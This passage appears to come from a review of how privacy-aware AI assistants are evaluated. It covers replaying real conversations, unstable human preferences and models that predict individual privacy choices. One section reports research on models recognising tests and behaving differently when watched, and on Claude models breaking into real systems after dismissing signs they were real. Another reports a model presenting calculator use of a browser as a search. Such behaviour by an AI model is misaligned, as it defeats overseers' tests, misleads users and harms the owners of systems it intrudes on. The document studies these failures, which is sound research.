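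These scores also depend on who decides which disclosures are improper. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticises tests that leave this to a language model. In one example, the labels required the assistant to tell a potential employer about a job applicant's past violation of medication rules, so an assistant that withheld it would have lost marks.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and agents' work as coming from tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

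These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which is probably more than they notice unprompted. Counting how often models mention a test on their own underestimates their awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. All the models found records generated by Claude models more lifelike than others, so a different selection of real records can change which model appears most aware.

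A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0 per cent of the time, but roughly 8 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being in a test. Suppression may have side effects, so the rate in real use may differ. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it mentioned being in a test too often.

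By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent, and another in which remarks about being in a test had limited effect on behaviour. The effect probably differs between models, so a developer can't assume it is negligible for a particular assistant.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, but it may also behave badly because it expects no real consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that its audits before release had given no warning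 of misalignment this severe.

Telling a model that it is in real use does not remove its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still gave a probability of 15 to 55 per cent that they were in a test. Test designers may not need to remove every suspicion, however. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A user's request that looks like an exam question will look like one in real use too, so a test containing it still represents real use. A fake email account with only three messages makes a test less representative, because real users' accounts don't look like that.

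### Replaying real conversations

One response is to build the test from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), of OpenAI, take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see whether their predictions were right.

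GPT-5.2 had difficulty telling the replays from real use. When the researchers asked it to classify its own conversations, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of ordinary test conversations as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ones. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of that for real use. GPT-5.2 often recognised ordinary tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

Replays also predicted changes in behaviour fairly well. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, replays predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replays were right 84 per cent of the time.

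Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was in how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which better engineering could reduce.

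A bigger limitation for a socially aware assistant is that each replay produces only one reply, and neither the user nor anyone else reacts to it. If the new model tells Charlie about Bob's accident, a checker can flag the disclosure, but the replay won't show whether Bob minds. The sample also excluded business accounts, where many conversations about colleagues and meetings presumably take place. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, but the people they wrote about may never have been asked.

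Even a very large sample can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. If none appears, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per million, 30 times the true rate. An assistant that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures.

### Over-sampling rare contexts on purpose

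Developers can't stage emergencies in trials with people, but they can simulate a thousand car accidents, or a thousand disclosures to an abusive former partner, without harming anyone. Deliberately including more of these cases in a test than occur in real use isn't a flaw if developers use the results correctly.

Over-sampling gives a better estimate of the failure rate within the rare context. Return to the assistant that fails in 1 per cent of one-to-one chats and 30 per cent of group chats. A random sample of 1,000 real chats contains about 100 group chats, which gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points on their failure rate. A simulated test with 500 chats of each kind reduces this to 2.0 points. The raw failure rate in that test would be 15.5 per cent, which is not an estimate of anything in real use. But if the developer weights the two rates by their real shares, the result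 is again 3.9 per cent:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

This overall figure also has a smaller standard error, 0.45 points compared with 0.61 for the random sample. Williams and colleagues suggest finding rare failures in a similar way, by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the skew.

The correction works only if the developer knows how common each context is in real use and the simulated group chats are typical of real ones. The simulation can't establish either. If group chats could make up anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent of real use, the overall failure rate could be from 1.3 to 3.9 per cent, however many chats the developer simulates.

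Many stress tests fail the second condition by design. Goel and Gurevych used an automated search that altered scenarios and favoured those in which trial agents completed the task but leaked information. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but nobody knows how often such scenarios occur in real use, so the results can't be weighted by frequency. Goel and Gurevych therefore use their leak rates to rank agents, not to estimate how often they would leak in real use. The ranking is based on hard cases and could be different for ordinary tasks.

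A stress test can still show that a failure is possible, which is often enough reason to fix it. In the same study, when agents had to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing, leaks fell from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent of the tasks they attempted, averaged over three models. The agents also completed more tasks. There is some evidence that such a fix can also help in use. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in its own long-running agents, and reported in 2026 that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

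## Why do people's answers not settle what they want?

Every test of a socially aware assistant needs some record of what people want, such as a payoff table, a persona or a label on a disclosure. The obvious way to get one is to ask people, who often give conflicting answers to questions that ought to be equivalent. A developer who changes the questionnaire may therefore end up with a different simulated society.

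### Preferences that form during the question

The clearest demonstrations come from gambling, where the odds and payoffs are exact. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

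Of the 173 students, 127 asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, even though anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred across six pairs.

| | Higher price for safe bet | Higher price for long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

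Carelessness alone can't explain these figures. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p and sometimes slips, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If a and b are the shares in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, this model implies:

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, but the two kinds of mismatch would then be equally common, instead of 42.5 and 3.1 per cent.

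Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set prices and make choices in different ways. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. When they choose, they give the odds more weight. The researchers also tested 14 students individually, with real money. They asked each question three times and reminded the students of their earlier answers before the last round. Six students still priced the other bet higher every time they had chosen the safe one, and five did so sometimes. The researchers then explained the inconsistency to 11 students and urged them to resolve it, but two refused to change anything.

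Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that the effect also appeared among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other, according to Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*. The effect also occurs outside gambling. Slovic describes a study in which 74 per cent of people chose $1,600 in eighteen months over $2,500 in five years, while 75 per cent put a higher price on the later payment.

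Slovic concludes from results like these that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already have. The form of the question influences what they construct. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his co-workers argue that the most important feature counts for more when people choose than when they put numbers on a trade-off.

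How a developer asks about privacy could matter for Harold, the uncle in Times Square whose privacy the *Elessar* assistant weighs against his nephew's enjoyment. If the developer asks Harold to choose who may see his location, privacy may determine his choice. If the developer asks him to state a weight for privacy, he may give a lower one than his choices imply. That difference could change the assistant's decision, which switches at a weight of 3.

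### Wording, order and the numbers on a scale

Surveys of attitudes have a related problem, because people use every part of a question to work out what it means. In an experiment reported in *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), interviewers asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw a ladder with eleven points, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but the points were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for others. One of the six lowest points was chosen by 34 per cent of people who saw the 0 to 10 ladder, but only 13 per cent of those who saw the −5 to +5 ladder.

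Schwarz and colleagues found a similar effect when 22 students judged somebody else's answer, which a dislike of giving oneself a negative score would not explain. The students read that a person had rated their satisfaction with their health one step above the bottom of a scale. They guessed that the person had seen a doctor once in the past month when that step was numbered 1, and 2.2 times when it was numbered −4. The negative numbers apparently changed the meaning of the lowest point from the absence of something good to the presence of something bad. Different numbers on the *Elessar* survey's five-point scales might have put some students in different attitude groups.

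These question effects are fairly robust. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated thirteen psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including three about questionnaires:

- **Wording:** In the original American study, from 1941, 62 per cent of people said "no" when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy. Only 46 per cent said "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them.
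- **Order:** Americans in 1950 were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first answered a question about communist countries admitting American reporters.
- **Response options:** In 1985, fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when that was the highest option on the list than when it was near the bottom. They seem to have treated the middle of the list as normal.

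A developer could easily run into all three. People may answer "Should your assistant be allowed to tell colleagues where you are?" more strictly than "Should it be forbidden from doing so?" Alice may be more tolerant of Charlie's phone ringing in a meeting if she has just asked for permission to take her own urgent calls.

A poor question sometimes shifts only one group's answers. If it shifted everybody's equally, the ranking of people from most to least private would stay the same. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, summarises a survey of 2,267 people in which 44.0 per cent of Republicans agreed that "global warming" was real and 60.2 per cent agreed that "climate change" was. Democrats' answers barely differed, at 86.9 and 86.4 per cent. The gap between the parties was 42.9 points with the first phrase and 26.2 with the second. Simulated societies seeded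 from a survey depend on such differences between people, so an uneven shift would distort them even if the developer corrected the average.

### Imagined choices and real ones

Even a clear, neutral question can get a misleading answer if nothing depends on the answer. The difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called hypothetical bias. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 115 estimates of this bias from 77 studies and found that stated amounts were on average 21 per cent higher than real ones.

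Some researchers ask people directly what they would pay. Others show people products with different features and prices and infer the value of each feature from their choices. According to *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from Schmidt's institute, IfM, indirect methods overestimated real payments by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Marketing researchers had generally assumed that indirect methods were more accurate because they look more like shopping. Making a question resemble a real decision therefore does not guarantee a more realistic answer.

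Developers can't just correct every answer about an assistant for a 21 per cent overstatement. That average comes from consumer goods, and people don't buy a phone's silence the way they buy goods in a shop. If everyone overstated every value by the same proportion, no correction would be necessary, because the ranking of options would stay the same. The ranking can change when people exaggerate some values more than others. Suppose Harold overstates his concern for privacy by 21 per cent while his nephew Frank states his enjoyment accurately. If the stated weight for Harold's privacy is 4, the true weight is 3.3, and telling only Frank's mother is still the best option. If the stated weight is 3.5, the true weight is 2.9, and telling only her ties with telling everyone.

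### The gift-card experiment

Real consequences don't guarantee a stable answer either. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein offered women shopping at a mall near Pittsburgh a gift card for filling in a survey about spending. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, which was within arm's reach. Others chose from a sheet describing both.

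| Situation | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Chose freely, identified card described first | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Received the identified card, could swap | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

Everyone in the table chose between $10 with anonymity and $12 without it. The women in the first row had to decide whether to sell their privacy for $2, and those in the last row whether to buy it for $2. Standard economic theory predicts the same choices in both rows, but they differed by 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 29 to 56). The order of the descriptions may also have mattered, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.056).

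In a further group, the anonymous card was also the more valuable one, and 95.7 per cent took it, so the women weren't choosing carelessly. They evidently liked both money and anonymity but had no fixed sense of how much money anonymity was worth. Surveys may therefore be quite reliable where one option is better in every respect, but the difficult cases for a socially aware assistant, such as an urgent call in a quiet meeting, require the kind of trade-off that was unstable here.

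The experiment can't fully separate attachment to privacy from a general reluctance to give up what one has. Women who were given the anonymous card kept it more often than women who chose freely picked it, and the same was true of the identified card. Either explanation leaves developers with the same problem, because an assistant that shares nothing until its user agrees could make people seem to value privacy highly, while one that shares until its user objects could make them seem to hardly care.

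Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, found an even larger difference in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. Sellers often ask about twice what buyers offer, but here the ratio was sixteen to one. The payments were hypothetical, which may have inflated either figure. The gift-card result is better evidence that the starting point matters, although it comes from a single mall and only $2 was at stake.

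### The privacy paradox

People who say they worry about privacy still disclose personal information freely, an apparent contradiction known as the privacy paradox. Acquisti and colleagues review some of the evidence. In one experiment, people who had said they were very concerned about privacy answered personal questions in return for small discounts. In a 2002 study, 82 per cent of online shoppers were willing to give personal data to new shopping sites for a chance to win $100. In another survey, most people said they were concerned, but only 47 per cent were willing to pay anything for protection. Some economists have concluded that society places little value on privacy.

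There are good reasons to doubt their view, which implies that an assistant should ignore what Alice says about privacy and learn from what she does.

One explanation for the privacy paradox, the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and what they disclose, is that studies often compare a general attitude with a specific act. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts behaviour well only when the two match in action, target, context and time. Alice's answer to "How worried are you about privacy?" may roughly predict how much she discloses over a year, but it should not be expected to predict whether she will give a particular shop her postcode on Tuesday. The legal scholar Daniel Solove similarly argues that a decision to disclose concerns the risks in one situation, so it is a mistake to infer from it how much someone values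 privacy in general.

People may also disclose information because they see nothing wrong with who will receive it or how it will be used. Helen Nissenbaum, who proposed the theory of contextual integrity, and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin asked people to judge short scenarios that specified who would receive the information and how the recipient would use it. The judgments depended heavily on these details. On this view, a patient who tells a doctor everything but objects when the doctor tells an advertiser is being consistent.

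Sometimes people have little real choice. Acquisti and colleagues point out that privacy decisions usually come bundled with something else. A pharmacy's loyalty card gives discounts but also records sensitive purchases, and some websites let people comment only through a social network that tracks them. Using such a service shows that people accepted the whole bundle, perhaps grudgingly, but not how much they valued the privacy they gave up. Acquisti and colleagues also suggest a vicious circle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, accept offers for their data, and then have even less.

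The gift-card experiment fits these replies only partly. The choice wasn't bundled with anything else and the terms were clear, yet nine in ten women who started with the identified card kept it. Half of those who started with the anonymous card, however, turned down an extra $2 to switch. Depending on which group an economist saw, they would have concluded that shoppers don't care about privacy or that many do. The experiment therefore undermines the inference that people who disclose information don't care about privacy, but it doesn't show that their stated concerns are any more accurate.

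### Noise, missing context or no preference yet

If Alice says on Monday that her phone should vibrate when Bob calls, and on Thursday that it should ring, a developer can interpret the change in at least three ways.

| Reading | What further questions would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a real preference | Answers vary at random, even when the question stays the same | Repeat the question |
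| A preference that depends on an unstated context | Answers settle once the question specifies the context | Specify the context |
| No preference yet | Answers follow the default, order or format, even in a fully specified context | Give experience first |

If Alice has a preference but sometimes answers wrongly by accident, asking her the same question several times works well. With a 20 per cent chance of error each time and independent errors, the majority of three answers is wrong only 10.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). But repetition removes only random errors. If the question is slanted, averaging many answers gives a more precise estimate of the slanted answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked everything three times, and most of their students still contradicted themselves in the same direction.

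Alice may instead have been thinking of a casual call on Monday and an emergency on Thursday. Both answers would then be right, and averaging them would lose the information the assistant needs. The developer should ask again and state who is calling, why, and who else is in the room. The German success ladders may partly have the same problem, since people had to guess whether the bottom meant a lack of success or outright failure. Adding these details makes the questionnaire longer, and nobody could ask Alice about all 320 combinations of features counted earlier for her phone.

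More detail might not have helped the gift-card shoppers, who already knew the value and privacy terms of each card. Because the researchers assigned the starting card at random, the 42-point gap is also an estimate of the minimum share of women whose choice depended on which card they started with. Up to 58 per cent may have had a settled preference, but the others apparently had no stable answer to discover. The starting card could itself be part of the context, perhaps because a shopper takes it as a hint about which choice is normal. Some of these women would then have context-dependent preferences, but an assistant should hardly treat those as the user's considered view.

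When people have no settled preference, the best remedy is probably to let them try the options for a while before asking what they prefer. Slovic cites two studies that finally eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experience can therefore make answers consistent, but these studies don't show that the answers became truer, because people may have learned only to avoid the penalties.

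Experience with an assistant could shape preferences in the same way. Someone who has spent a month with a silent phone may come to like silence, and someone whose phone rang may stop noticing it. A developer could check for this by assigning the starting setting at random, letting everyone change it freely, and asking about their preferences after a few weeks. If the two groups then want much the same thing, the preference probably doesn't depend on where they started. If they still want different things, the developer can't use the survey to decide which default is right and has to consider other factors, such as which mistakes are easier to undo. For example, a late message usually does less lasting damage than a secret that reaches the wrong person.

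### Naming the values at stake

An immersive scenario is an easier substitute for experience. It describes a situation vividly enough for people to imagine being in it. Ajmeri and colleagues used such scenarios in *Elessar*'s two-round survey. They intended the plain first round to engage the students. The second round added notes on the values at stake, which were meant to help the students make informed decisions.

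The notes may well have helped. A student who ticked "share with everyone" for the airport might not have thought about an empty house until the note mentioned security. But the notes might also have steered the students, because somebody had to decide which values were relevant and which of them sharing promotes or harms. A student who reads that a choice harms privacy may avoid it because the researchers seem to disapprove, much as a change in wording moved Republicans' answers about the climate by 16 points.

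Slovic discusses the same dilemma in medicine. A doctor who explains the options to a patient is supposed to help the patient express a preference, but if the preference forms during the explanation, the doctor is helping to create it. Slovic and two co-workers proposed that survey designers accept this role and act "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". That advice is reasonable for a public decision in which everyone can inspect the process, but riskier for a company that designs the survey, builds the assistant and profits when people share more.

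*Elessar* does not compare the answers from the two rounds, so it offers no evidence on whether the notes informed or steered the students. Even a comparison would be hard to interpret, because all the students saw the plain version first and any change might come from the notes, practice or noise. A better design would randomly assign people to answer either the plain version twice or the plain version and then the version with notes. If 15 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second changed their answers, the notes would account for only about 10 of those 25 percentage points.

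To detect steering, the developer could add groups that read the same facts in a different order, or in notes written by either a supporter or an opponent of sharing. If the answers differ depending on who wrote the notes, the notes are steering people. If they don't, people are probably responding to the facts.

Even when the versions agree, the answers may be wrong, so the developer needs to check them against something outside the survey. A study of older people's health, also in USC Dornsife's summaries, used mortality as that check. Survey designers commonly advise asking people to rate their health before asking specific health questions, so that those questions can't influence the rating. Lee and Schwarz found that asking for the rating afterwards changed the answers of Spanish speakers but not those of English speakers. It also made the ratings predict mortality more consistently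 across ethnic and linguistic groups. In this case, the influence that designers had tried to avoid improved the answers. For a location-sharing assistant, the developer could check whether the plain answers or the informed ones better predict whether people later regret what it shared.

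## Can a person's preferences be predicted from a few answers?

Developers can't ask Alice about every situation, so they would like to ask her about a few and predict her preferences in the rest. The assistant could act on these predictions, and a simulated Alice built from her real answers could replace a generic persona in tests. But if the assistant and the simulated Alice use the same predictions, the test can't reveal mistakes in those predictions, for the same reason that *Elessar*'s scores couldn't reveal mistakes in its survey.

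### Three answers and a thousand other people

An early result looked promising. Emami Naeini, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Expectations and Preferences in an IoT World*, asked roughly 1,000 Americans how they felt about data collection by everyday devices, such as video cameras in a department store. Their model used a person's decisions in three scenarios to predict that person's other preferences, with an average accuracy of up to 86 per cent.

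The model learned from those three answers and from some 14,000 answers by the other participants, who had each judged about 14 scenarios. Unless the person's own three answers got extra weight, the model must have learned mostly what people have in common, for example that they mind temperature sensors less than iris scanners. It correctly predicted whether people would allow the data collection about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. That is a real gain, but much of it may come from preferences that people share.

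Prediction gets harder when a decision affects several people. If an assistant predicts each person's wishes with 79 per cent accuracy and its errors are independent, it will be right about all three people in a group only 49 per cent of the time. In *Sharing Policies in Multiuser Privacy Scenarios*, Fogues, Murukannaiah and colleagues studied cases where people disagree about sharing information that concerns them all, and considered their arguments as well as their preferences and the context.

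### Judging messages instead of stating rules

People often find it hard to say in advance what an assistant may disclose, so *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked them to judge ready-made messages. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, a survivor of intimate partner violence. The vaguest message is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing one names Emily and the place where she attended a meeting, and says that she jogs in the park every morning.

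Each scenario had nine such messages, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. A language model wrote the messages and the researchers checked them. The 60 scenarios came from the collection of improper disclosures that Shao and colleagues built for *PrivacyLens*. The researchers randomly assigned 169 American adults to imagine being the sender, the subject or the recipient, and told them that either a person or an AI agent would send the message. Most participants judged ten scenarios, and the study collected 1,650 sets of nine answers, or 14,850 yes-or-no ratings.

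*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned these ratings into a dataset for testing predictions. The table shows how often participants accepted each kind of message.

| | Not identifiable | Partly identifiable | Fully identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.76% | 56.91% | 36.73% |
| Moderately detailed | 67.64% | 51.03% | 33.33% |
| Very detailed | 55.94% | 44.42% | 29.21% |

Identifying the person lowered acceptance of a general message by 37 points, while adding full detail without identifying anyone lowered it by 18. In 72 per cent of cases, participants accepted some of the nine messages and rejected others. Asking them only whether to share the information would have missed these distinctions.

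Participants did not accept significantly fewer messages overall from an AI agent than from a person, but they disliked identifying details more when an agent sent them. In scenarios about somebody else's information, recipients accepted fully identifiable messages 13 to 15 percentage points less often from an agent than from a person, and anonymous messages with more detail 14 to 16 points more often. These figures are less certain than the general pattern because they come from an exploratory analysis that treated the scenarios as independent, although the same 64 recipients rated them. Still, a developer who asks people what they would say themselves may get the wrong idea of what they want an assistant to say for them.

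A person's general attitude to privacy was also a poor predictor of these choices. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about their need for privacy were not significantly stricter overall, and differed from others mainly on identifiable messages. When the information was about someone else, people with a high need for privacy (one standard deviation above the mean) accepted an estimated 15.1 per cent of fully identifiable messages, compared with 25.4 per cent for those one standard deviation below the mean. For anonymous messages, the two rates were almost the same.

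### How much one answer says about another

Guo and colleagues compared sets of answers by counting how many of the nine messages got the same response. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same role agreed on 59 per cent of the messages on average. One person's answers to two different scenarios matched on 64 per cent.

The baseline for both figures is about 54 per cent, which is how often two people would agree if they answered independently, each accepting messages at the rates in the table above. Knowing the scenario adds about 5 points of agreement, and knowing the person adds about 10. People have weak tendencies that carry over between scenarios. The researchers conclude that an assistant shouldn't rely on a fixed user profile. That seems right, although the 64 per cent doesn't show how much of the variation comes from context. Nobody judged the same scenario twice, so some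 of the differences may come from unstable answers, like those of the gamblers and shoppers described earlier.

*CIDER* gave language models a participant's answers to a few scenarios and asked them to predict the participant's nine answers to a new one. GPT-5.4 made the best predictions.

| Earlier scenarios | Answers required | GPT-5.4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 61.87% |
| 1 | 9 | 65.37% |
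| 4 | 36 | 71.07% |
| 6 | 54 | 72.45% |

Answering 54 questions would take about seven minutes at the pace of the original study. That is acceptable for setting up an assistant, but it is more than "a few answers", and the last 18 questions add only 1.4 points.

Simple rules do about as well as GPT-5.4 when it has little or no history of a person's answers. Giving the more common answer for each cell of the acceptance table, without reading the scenario or knowing anything about the person, would be right about 62 per cent of the time, which matches GPT-5.4 with no history. Copying the person's answers from one other scenario would be right 64 per cent of the time, nearly as good as GPT-5.4 with one scenario. GPT-5.4 does better than these rules when it has a longer history, partly because of the scenarios' content. With six scenarios reduced to the level of detail and identifiability of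 each message, it was right 68.69 per cent of the time, nearly 4 points lower than when it could also read what the scenarios were about.

The paper also reports that in 68 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4's predictions were closer to a person's answers than the average of other people's answers was. This comparison may favour the model. If three out of four other people said yes, their average is 0.75, which counts as partly wrong even when the person also said yes. Comparing the model with a majority vote would have been fairer.

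### Wrongful disclosure and needless withholding

At 72.45 per cent accuracy, an assistant that decides on ten messages in ten different situations will misjudge an average of about 2.8. If the errors are independent, it has a 4 per cent chance of getting all ten right (0.7245¹⁰ ≈ 0.04). Everyday messages should be easier to judge, because the researchers chose scenarios that break privacy norms and participants said yes to almost exactly half the messages.

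There are two kinds of error. A wrongful disclosure sends something the person would have rejected, and needless withholding holds back something they would have accepted. Guo and colleagues give separate rates for each kind of message. Weighting Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates by how often participants accepted each kind gives wrongful disclosure in about 14 per cent of all messages and needless withholding in about 15 per cent. About 28 per cent of the messages Sonnet would send would be unwelcome.

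Accuracy can improve while wrongful disclosures increase. The table shows GPT-5.4's errors on the most revealing message, again weighted by how often participants accepted it.

| | No history | Six scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful disclosure | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| Needless withholding | 26.6% | 16.1% |
| All errors | 28.0% | 23.1% |

With no history, GPT-5.4 almost always predicted that people would reject this message. The history helped it identify some who would accept it, but also led it to disclose wrongly five times as often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. If a wrongful disclosure is four times as bad as needless withholding, and p is the probability that the person would accept the message, then sending it has an expected harm of 4(1 − p) and withholding it has an expected harm of p. The assistant should therefore send it only if p is above 0.8. The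 models in *CIDER* gave only yes-or-no predictions, which don't distinguish a p of 0.55 from a p of 0.95.

An assistant can also ask the user when it is unsure. *SoSharP*, by Fogues, Murukannaiah and colleagues, presents an agent that does this for sharing things like party photos. It learns from each decision and asks only when it needs to. But when a message is about Emily, the user who answers is not the person at risk.

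### Interviews with 1,000 people

A more ambitious approach is to collect far more than a few answers from a person and build a digital twin, a language model that answers new questions as that person would. In the well-known study *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. A language model then predicted each person's survey answers from their interview transcript.

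The study's first results became known for an accuracy of 85 per cent. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked them the same questions again two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by each person's own consistency. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the 85 per cent is therefore not how often the model gave the same answer as the person. A later version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures. The last column below shows them divided by the average consistency.

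| Basis for the prediction | Same answer as the person | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's retest consistency is reasonable, because a model can't be expected to predict answers that people don't repeat. But it raises every method's score, including that of a method that uses no information about the person and still gets 75 per cent. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between that method and the retest the twin closes. A twin built from the interview closes half of it, and one built from the interview and survey together closes two-thirds.

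Retest consistency is not a strict ceiling either, because a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers a question at random, saying yes 80 per cent of the time and no otherwise. Two of their answers match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes is right 80 per cent of the time. If every survey question had two options and were equally unstable, a perfect model could reach about 88 per cent when the retest rate is 79.5 per cent. The twins may therefore have more room for improvement than the last column suggests. *CIDER* has no retest, so nobody knows how close 72.45 per cent is to the best possible result.

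Developers who can't interview every user for two hours may still be able to predict users' answers from less information. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Interviewees directly stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten, so the model must have inferred many of the others.

The twins did much worse at predicting what people would do with real money. In five economic games about trust and sharing, the average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Opinions about trust apparently didn't help the model predict how trusting someone would be in a game. A developer should therefore be cautious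 about using Alice's opinions on privacy to predict what she will accept from her phone.

### Nineteen new studies

A second set of twins comes from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. In the first tests, these twins had a raw accuracy of 72 per cent, or 88 per cent relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to join 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with their twin's. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring by algorithm.

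Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, with the error measured as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
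| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of additional answers made no significant difference to the twins' accuracy compared with demographics alone. They did improve the twins' ranking of people, but the correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results.

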